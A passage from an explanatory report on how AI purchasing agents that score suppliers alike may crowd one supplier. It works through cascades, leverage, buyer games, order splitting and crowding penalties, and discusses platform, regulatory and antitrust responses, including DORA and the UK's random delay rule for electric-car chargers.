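In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, Henning and colleagues (2025) tested language models in an experiment known for producing price bubbles among people. The models mostly traded close to the asset's real value and produced only mild bubbles, but their strategies varied less than people's.

Less copying helps, but agents that score the same information in similar ways can still crowd one supplier. The lack of variety in Henning and colleagues' experiment is therefore at least as relevant to purchasing as the lack of bubbles.

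#### Copying may pay better in purchasing

In a financial market, prices change quickly when people buy. If earlier buyers had good information, an asset's price already reflects it, so there is less to gain by following them. A supplier's price may stay the same for weeks, so it can make sense to copy other buyers.

Suppose one of two equally priced suppliers is better, and each buyer's private clue about which one is right 70% of the time. Buyers choose one after another and can see the earlier choices. If the first two both choose A, a third buyer whose clue points to B should still choose A. The two earlier choices each multiply the odds in favour of A by 7/3, and the buyer's own clue multiplies them by 3/7, so the odds are

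$$\frac{7}{3}\times\frac{7}{3}\times\frac{3}{7} = \frac{7}{3}$$

This means A is still 70% likely to be better. Every later buyer faces the same calculation and also chooses A, so later choices add no new information.

The first two buyers are both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both right 49% of the time. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the process starts again, assuming a buyer with evenly balanced evidence follows its own clue. All later buyers therefore choose the worse supplier in 9 out of 58 cases, or about one in six.

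Purchasing agents don't usually see other buyers' orders, but they do see how many reviews a supplier has. All three models in the ACES mock shop preferred products with more reviews. An early mistake can therefore spread through review counts to buyers whose own information would have led them to choose differently. The models in Hansen and Lee's test acted independently, but they may still repeat earlier buyers' mistakes in a shop that displays popularity next to each product.

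### How much of this applies to purchasing

The four cases differ in which of their parts also apply to companies buying goods:

| Case | Also likely in purchasing | Less likely in purchasing |
|---|---|---|
| Funds in 2007 | Companies that use the same data and vendors depend on each other without knowing it | Falling prices force borrowers to sell |
| Flash crash in 2010 | A program that ignores price uses up the capacity of everyone on the other side | Prices recover within an hour |
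| MakerDAO in 2020 | Automated bidders drop out for the same reason, and the few left can name their price | Auctions end within minutes |
| Electric cars | Many buyers respond to the same posted price at once | The product can't wait in a warehouse |

The electric cars are probably the closest match to AI purchasing agents, because they are buying something they need and nobody has to sell. MakerDAO's auctions resemble a purchasing auction in which suppliers compete to offer the lowest price. If most of the suppliers' bidding programs failed together, the buyer could pay far too much.

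#### Borrowing and forced trades

Leverage can turn a small fall in prices into a large wave of selling. Suppose an investor has 100 of its own money and 800 of shares, and its lender won't let the ratio go above eight. If prices fall by 1%, the shares are worth 792 and the investor's own money shrinks to 92. It may now hold only 736 of shares, so it has to sell 56, or 7% of what it started with. In general, if leverage is $\lambda$ and prices fall by a fraction $x$, the investor must sell a fraction

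$$(\lambda - 1)\,x$$

of its original holding. An investor that hasn't borrowed has $\lambda = 1$ and doesn't have to sell anything.

Most companies that buy parts or hire trucks aren't forced to sell when prices fall. A manufacturer can keep the steel in its warehouse when steel gets cheaper. Forced selling probably did the most damage in 2007, so the size of those losses is a poor guide to how bad a purchasing failure would be.

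However, a factory about to run out of a part may have to pay almost any price or stop work. Its orders then resemble the 2010 selling program, which kept selling whatever the price. If many factories run short at once, each one's urgent orders make the part scarcer for the others.

#### Speed and delivery times

An agent can place an order in seconds, but a late delivery may take weeks to become apparent. A supplier's outstanding orders roughly equal the number it receives per day multiplied by the lead time in days. If 50 buyers each order once a day and deliveries take 20 days, about 1,000 orders are outstanding before the first one can be late.

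Traders in the flash crash saw prices falling from one second to the next, but purchasing agents may get no such warning unless the supplier updates its quotes. When a failure develops over days, people have more time to step in if they are monitoring the agents.

#### Substitutes and recovery

Shares in a company are interchangeable, so prices can recover as soon as buyers return. In 2007, the funds that had kept their positions recovered most of their losses within a day. Money lost in trades at the wrong price went to the other party.

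When a supplier stops production, bargain hunters cannot replace the lost goods as they can replace missing buyers in a market crash. A part from another supplier may not fit, or the buyer may have to test it first. A purchasing failure is therefore likely to start more slowly than a market crash and last much longer, as happened when storms and contamination closed plants that made intravenous fluids and infant formula.

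If agents merely crowd a supplier that is working normally, recovery could be quicker because its rivals are still open and orders can move to them once quotes reflect the backlog.

#### Stocks

Inventory lets buyers wait, as spare cash did for some traders in 2007. A manufacturer with ten days of parts can keep producing if its supplier stops for a week.

If all buyers hold the same amount of stock, they can all run out at once. Suppose fifty factories depend on one supplier and each has enough parts for ten days. If the supplier closes, all fifty will need a replacement on the same morning ten days later. If their stocks range evenly from five to fifteen days, about five factories run out each day, and other suppliers have longer to respond. Agents that all use the same formula to set stock levels would bring the factories closer to running out together.

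If the original supplier reopens and can produce 25% more than its customers use each day, it still needs 40 days to replace ten days of stock for all of them. Orders stay above normal until then, which can add to the bullwhip effect.

#### Contracts

Many companies buy under contracts that fix prices or quantities for months or years. These companies can't move all their orders overnight because a score has changed, so the contracts limit how quickly demand can concentrate. Financial traders rarely have a comparable restriction on selling shares.

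When supplies run short, a supplier will often serve its contract customers first, which leaves less for buyers whose agents choose a supplier afresh for each order. Those buyers are also the most likely to have chosen the same supplier because of its latest scores. But a long contract doesn't help a company whose supplier has failed if every other supplier has already promised its output to someone else.

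## Ways to spread demand and who has reason to use them

A buyer that leaves the best-scored supplier pays the full cost of moving, while other buyers get part of the benefit. Buyers may therefore all stay with that supplier even when the group would be better off if some of them left.

### A game with two buyers and two suppliers

Suppose two buyers each choose between suppliers A and B. A year's supply from A is worth 14 to a buyer, and a year's supply from B is worth 10. Each supplier fails in 5% of years, independently of the other. A buyer whose supplier fails loses 40 if it alone is looking for a replacement, and 100 if the other buyer is looking too.

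The table shows one buyer's expected gain for the year:

| This buyer uses | Other buyer uses A | Other buyer uses B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.00 | 11.85 |
| B | 7.85 | 5.00 |

A is the better choice for each buyer whatever the other does, so both choose it and gain 18 in total. If one of them chose B instead, their total gain would be 19.70.

To see where the gap comes from, let $p$ be the chance that a supplier fails, $H$ the loss when both buyers need a replacement and $L$ the loss when only one does. A buyer that moves from A to B lowers its own expected loss by

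$$d = p(1-p)(H-L)$$

which is 2.85 here, and it lowers the other buyer's expected loss by the same amount. If A is worth $a$ more than B, a buyer moves on its own when $a$ is less than $d$, but the two buyers together gain from the move whenever $a$ is less than $2d$. With $a$ at 4, the move is worth making and nobody makes it.

Exactly one of the two buyers has to move to B, the worse supplier. Goodwill alone doesn't ensure this, because if both move to help each other, they get only 5 each. The buyer that stays with A could pay the other between 1.15 and 2.85 a year, and both would come out ahead.

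#### Buyers that would move without being asked

Some buyers have enough to lose that they would leave A anyway. Suppose that when A fails, B serves the first buyer before the second, so the first loses 60 and the second loses 140. The second buyer can save 4.75 by moving to B, more than the 4 it gives up. Small buyers without contracts are often last in the queue, so they have the most reason to avoid a crowded supplier.

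In March 2000, a fire damaged a Philips plant in New Mexico that made chips for both Nokia and Ericsson. Nokia quickly secured replacements, but Ericsson had no other source for some of its chips and lost roughly $400 million in sales.

A very large buyer may also diversify unprompted. If one company owned both buyers in the game, it would compare 18 with 19.70 and split its orders.

However, a purchasing agent that scores suppliers only on price, lead time and quality leaves out $d$, so its buyer may stay with A even when moving would benefit the buyer. Adding $d$ to the score fixes this without any cooperation between buyers.

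### Splitting orders can make buyers fail together

Buyers can also reduce their own risk in a way that makes joint failure more likely. Suppose three buyers can buy from the same three suppliers, each of which fails in 5% of years. A buyer can keep working if it loses up to half of its supplies, but has to stop if it loses more.

| Arrangement | A given buyer stops | All three stop together |
|---|---|---|
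| All use the same supplier | 5% | 1 year in 20 |
| Each uses a different supplier | 5% | 1 year in 8,000 |
| Each splits its orders equally among all three | 0.7% | 1 year in 138 |
| Each splits its orders between a different pair | 0.25% | 1 year in 8,000 |

When buyers split their orders among all three suppliers instead of using one each, each buyer's risk of a stoppage falls to about a seventh of what it was. But the buyers now have identical risks, so any failure that stops one stops them all, and a joint stoppage becomes 58 times as likely.

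Researchers who study banks call this the regulator's dilemma. Each bank can make itself safer by spreading its money over many assets, but if all banks end up with the same mixture, they can all fail at once. A regulator has to decide whether to let each bank minimise its own risk or to make banks differ from each other. The answer depends on how fast the damage grows with the number of failures. In the example, splitting among all three suppliers does less expected damage than using one each, unless damage grows faster than the cube of the number of buyers that stop. Under the cube rule, three stoppages at once do 27 times as much damage as one.

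Giving each buyer a different pair of suppliers, as in the last row, avoids the dilemma because each buyer has a backup and no two buyers have the same backup. Agents that share a score won't arrange this by themselves, because they would all choose the two top-scoring suppliers. All three buyers would then stop together one year in 400.

### What buyers can do

#### Split awards

In a split award, a buyer gives most of an order to one supplier and the rest to another, for example 70% and 30%. Dual sourcing means keeping two suppliers of the same item in regular use. Either way, if the first supplier fails, the second has already passed the buyer's tests.

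The main objection to using a second supplier is cost. Suppose the second supplier charges 4% more and gets 30% of the orders, which adds 1.2% to the buyer's spending. Testing its products and managing the relationship might add another 1%. If the first supplier fails in 5% of years, having a second one pays for itself only if it prevents a loss of at least 44% of annual spending each time. A loss that large is plausible when a missing part can stop a factory, but very unlikely for printer paper.

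Splitting orders also protects buyers less when they all use the same split. If all buyers divide their orders 70/30 between the same two suppliers and the larger fails, the smaller might raise its output by a quarter. It would then cover 37.5% of demand, leaving 62.5% unfilled.

#### A penalty for crowded suppliers

An agent can subtract points from a supplier's score according to how many other buyers depend on it. If supplier $j$ has a score of $S_j$ and a share $s_j$ of all orders, its adjusted score is

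$$S_j' = S_j - k\,s_j$$

where $k$ sets the size of the penalty. Take the five suppliers from earlier, with scores of 0.80, 0.76, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.64, and no noise. Suppose relying on the same supplier as the whole market costs a buyer 0.2 in expected losses, on the same scale as the scores, and relying on one with half the market costs 0.1. Orders settle where no buyer can get a better adjusted score by moving:

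| Penalty $k$ | Shares of orders | HHI | Average score | Average score minus expected losses from crowding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 53%, 33%, 13% | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

With $k$ at 0.2, each buyer counts only its own extra risk. With $k$ at 0.4, it also counts the risk its order adds for others, which gives the best result for the group. Buyers get 93% of the possible improvement by counting only their own risk, so in this example most of the damage comes from leaving crowding out of the score, and much less from buyers' indifference to each other. The two-buyer game is harsher because neither buyer can move part of its orders.

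Applying the penalty requires knowing a supplier's market share. Customers rarely know this, although a trading platform or the company that runs the agents might. Review counts are a rough substitute, but the shopping agents in the ACES mock shop favored products with high counts.

Old data could also make the penalty harmful. If the leading supplier had every order last month and all agents apply a penalty of 0.4, its adjusted score drops to 0.40. All the agents then switch to the second supplier, and next month they all leave that one too. Averaging shares over a longer period would help, as would letting agents reconsider only a fraction of their orders at a time.

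#### Reserved capacity

A buyer can pay a second supplier to keep some capacity available instead of ordering from it. In the two-buyer game, a buyer that stays with A but has first claim on B's capacity would lose 40 instead of 100 when A fails alone. It should be willing to pay up to 2.85 a year for that claim, less than the 4 it would give up by moving to B.

The fee's effect on other buyers depends on how supplier B uses it. If B builds more capacity, other buyers gain or at least lose nothing. If B only promises its existing spare capacity to whoever pays, the paying buyer gains at the expense of those behind it in the queue.

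Governments sometimes buy reserves of this kind. In 2023, the EU signed contracts that reserve capacity to make up to 325 million vaccine doses a year, for up to €160 million a year, or about 50 cents per dose of capacity. The reserve is meant to allow a quick response to a future pandemic, so most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay the fee directly.

#### Random choice among near-equals

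An agent can also choose at random among all suppliers whose scores are close to the best. With a margin of 0.05, buyers in the five-supplier example divide their orders equally between the top two, the HHI falls from 1 to 0.50, and the average score falls by 0.02. With a margin of 0.10, three suppliers share the orders, the HHI is 0.33, and the average score falls by 0.04. The larger crowding penalty lowers the HHI slightly more for the same loss of score, but random choice requires no information about other buyers.

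Each buyer's agent has to make its own random draw, or they will all choose the same supplier. The draw should come from an ordinary random number generator, since language models are bad at choosing randomly. The margin also gives suppliers just outside it a reason to inflate their scores. With a margin of 0.05, the third supplier gets no orders at its true score of 0.72, but a third of all orders at 0.75. Picking the better of two randomly chosen suppliers, the rule that worked well for computer servers, avoids this cut-off but often misses a supplier that is much better than the rest.

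### What platforms can do

A platform can see many buyers' orders at once, so it can spread demand without each buyer having to guess what the others will do. In the freight simulation, showing each carrier's remaining capacity was the only display change that clearly reduced crowding. Ezaki and colleagues note that a platform already has this information and could display it in one line. They expect the effect to be stronger when capacity is tighter, and suggest that a duty to disclose capacity could be a lighter alternative to regulating the AI models.

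Platforms may have reasons not to show agents how full each carrier is. A platform that takes a percentage of the freight price earns more per load when crowding pushes prices up, although it loses fees on loads that nobody delivers. Carriers made less money in the simulation when shippers could avoid crowded carriers. They may also not want rivals to see how busy they are, and detailed figures could help carriers coordinate their prices. Labels such as "available", "nearly full" and "full" would reveal less and might be enough to steer agents away from a full carrier.

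Shorter candidate lists, drawn at random for each buyer, also reduced concentration with two of the three companies' models. To find out how much of this came from the lists alone, Ezaki and colleagues replayed the agents' first-day choices with lists of different lengths, holding preferences, prices and capacity fixed. The top three carriers got 44% of first choices with three carriers on each list, 73% with ten and 80% with all twenty. Short lists therefore work mostly by leaving the favourite carrier off many buyers' lists.

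Ezaki and colleagues advise platforms to show buyers fewer than about ten suppliers, but their market had only twenty carriers. They don't know whether the limit is ten suppliers or half the market, which would be 2,500 on a platform with 5,000 suppliers. Buyers with unusual needs could also find no suitable supplier on a short list. And a platform that sells places on its list has a financial reason to show everyone the same paying suppliers.

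### What regulators can do

Regulators can check whether buyers' emergency plans would work if everyone used them at once. Suppose ten buyers each need 10 units a day from supplier A, and each names supplier B as its backup because B has 25 units a day to spare. Each plan looks sound by itself, but if A closes, the buyers will need 100 units a day from B, which is 75 more than it can supply.

The Bank of England tested for this kind of problem in a joint exercise with about 50 financial firms, completed in 2024. It gave them all the same market shock, asked what each would do, and then let them respond to the combined effects. Some funds were counting on loans that their banks said they wouldn't make. A health ministry could run a much simpler version for hospitals by asking each one where it would buy saline if the largest plant closed, and adding up the answers.

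#### The EU's law on technology suppliers

The EU already has a system for tracking financial firms' dependence on shared suppliers. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and other financial firms that depend on outside companies for computing and data services. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts with these suppliers and make it available to its regulator. Before signing a contract for an important function, the firm must consider how easily it could replace the supplier and whether it already relies on that supplier or on closely connected ones.

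The EU's financial supervisors combine the registers to find suppliers whose failure would disrupt many firms. In November 2025 they named 19 such companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The supervisors can inspect these companies and recommend changes. They can also fine a company that doesn't cooperate up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months.

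DORA's main contribution is to show supervisors how much firms rely on the same suppliers, which no single firm can see. It doesn't limit how many firms may use one supplier, and it is too early to say whether it has reduced concentration. A similar rule for purchasing could require buyers of essential goods to report their suppliers and, where they know them, the plants that make the goods. The paperwork would be easier to justify for cancer drugs than for office supplies. Companies that run purchasing agents keep digital records of the agents' choices, so they could probably supply much of the data cheaply.

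### Britain's random delay for electric-car chargers

Britain has a rule to stop car chargers from acting at the same moment. It has applied to most new chargers sold for homes and workplaces since 30 June 2022, according to the UK government's *Regulations*, a guide for sellers.

The UK government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require a charger to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds whenever it would otherwise start charging or change its rate. The charger picks a new delay each time, to the nearest second. It must be able to wait up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable over a network. The owner can cancel the delay, and it doesn't apply if something else has already added an equivalent one or while the charger is providing certain services to the electricity system.

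The delay makes demand rise more gradually, but a simple calculation suggests that it does little to lower the peak. In the earlier example of 1,000 cars that all start two hours of charging at midnight, demand jumps by 7 megawatts at once. With delays spread evenly over ten minutes, it climbs by about 12 kilowatts a second, which gives the grid time to respond. But all 1,000 cars are charging from ten past midnight until two o'clock, so the peak is still 7 megawatts. Spreading the starts over half an hour wouldn't lower it either, but spreading them over four hours would halve it.

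#### Evidence of its effect

There is public evidence on how companies and drivers responded to the rule, but little on how it affected the grid. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Charging Process Evaluation* (2024) found that, according to manufacturers, over 90% of charger models on sale in early 2023 had the required features, excluding security features that became compulsory later. Some sellers still had permission to sell non-compliant chargers. The evaluation called the use of random delays "immature" and found that drivers were more likely to ignore the smart features than to override them. Ignoring the features shouldn't matter much for a delay that is on by default.

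Chargers can create a new peak by running in the same cheap hours. Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025), in *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, fed charging data from 96 homes into simulations of two local networks. Once about 30% of the homes in a network had an electric car, a new peak at around 1 a.m. exceeded the evening one. At its highest, the new peak was 2.4 to 4 times as large as the evening peak. Samende and colleagues didn't test the random delay, but a ten-minute delay could hardly flatten a peak caused by hours of charging.

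One paper proposes that the local network operator pay aggregators, companies that each control many chargers, to spread out their demand. The operator would give each aggregator a range for its total demand, pay it for staying below the limit, and add a bonus for spreading charging more evenly. It could withhold money from an aggregator that went over. This directly addresses the incentive problem because aggregators would be paid for giving up the cheapest hour. The paper says the scheme can effectively reduce herding, but it reports results only for charging without the scheme and leaves real-time operation to future work.

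#### The planned replacement

The government plans to replace the 2021 rules, partly to close a loophole. It had intended to let drivers skip the delay for a single charge, but some companies let them switch it off permanently, according to the UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), a consultation document. The draft *The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* keeps the ten-minute default but restores the delay the next time the driver uses the charger. It also extends the rule to batteries and several kinds of electric heating.

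The government aimed to put the new rules before Parliament in the first half of 2026. The changes to the charger delay take effect six months after the rules are made, and the 2021 version applies until then. BEAMA (2026), a trade body for electrical manufacturers, said in February that the new rules couldn't work in their current form and asked for changes to reduce costs.

The draft also switches off the delay while a company directly controls an appliance. This makes sense if the company staggers its customers' charging. But in the trial by Samende and colleagues, an aggregator scheduled the cars, and they still charged together because the aggregator aimed for the cheapest hours. The government intends to deal with this through licence conditions for such companies.

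#### A delay for purchasing agents

The rule applies to a product's makers, which is simpler than persuading millions of owners. A similar rule could apply to the companies that build purchasing agents, for example by requiring each agent to wait a random time before acting on a new score or rating.

Delaying some agents' orders by ten minutes would protect a supplier's website from a sudden rush, but would do nothing about a backlog that builds up over days. To reduce the backlog, the delay would have to be longer than suppliers take to update their quotes, so that later agents can see what earlier ones did. Waiting a few days does little harm when a company is restocking a full warehouse, but a great deal when a production line has stopped.

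The consultation also recommends a random delay when appliances resume after a power cut, with the aim of making it compulsory from 2029. Purchasing agents may need a similar delay. After the AI outages of September 2026, for example, agents that had been offline for hours could have placed their delayed orders all at once.

### When a second supplier or model adds little

Two suppliers protect a buyer only if they don't fail for the same reason. Suppose a buyer picks two sellers that each fail in 5% of years, and there is a one-in-four chance that both get their goods from the same plant, whose failure stops both. The chance of losing both in a year is then

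$$0.25 \times 5\% + 0.75 \times 0.25\% \approx 1.4\%$$

or nearly six times the figure for two sellers known to be independent. A buyer can reduce this risk by asking for the plant's address in every bid and having its agent treat sellers that share a plant as one supplier. This won't reveal every shared ingredient further up the chain, but it costs very little.

Using several companies' AI models may also do little to spread demand. In the freight simulation, all three companies' models favoured the same carrier. Ezaki and colleagues call this a weak test of independent design, because only the models differed. Agents that different companies built from scratch might make more varied choices. A second model is still useful as a backup when the first is offline.

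### When buyers agree who buys from whom

The two buyers in the game could solve their problem by agreeing that one will use B, perhaps in return for a payment. If they compete with each other, that agreement could be illegal. EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that "share markets or sources of supply". US antitrust law also applies to agreements between buyers. The concern is that buyers who divide up suppliers no longer bid against each other, so they can force prices down.

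Buying together is often legal. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a joint purchasing group is unlikely to have market power if its members together have no more than 15% of the market where they buy and no more than 15% of the market where they sell. A group that small can do little to spread demand across a whole market, so it doesn't help much with crowding. A larger group has to show that the benefits outweigh the harm to competition and that customers get a fair share of those benefits.

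A buyer can normally decide by itself to split its orders, choose suppliers at random or penalise crowded ones. The legal risk grows when rivals' agents exchange purchasing plans, or when one software company collects those plans and tells each buyer where to order. A court could treat that as an agreement made through a go-between, even if the buyers never spoke to each other and only wanted to avoid a shortage.

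Authorities can make exceptions in an emergency. In April 2020, the European Commission assured makers of generic medicines that they could temporarily coordinate production of drugs for Covid-19 patients. Buyers that want to plan for a supplier's failure could ask for similar guidance in advance. Or they could give their plans to a regulator that combines them without showing any company what its rivals intend to buy.
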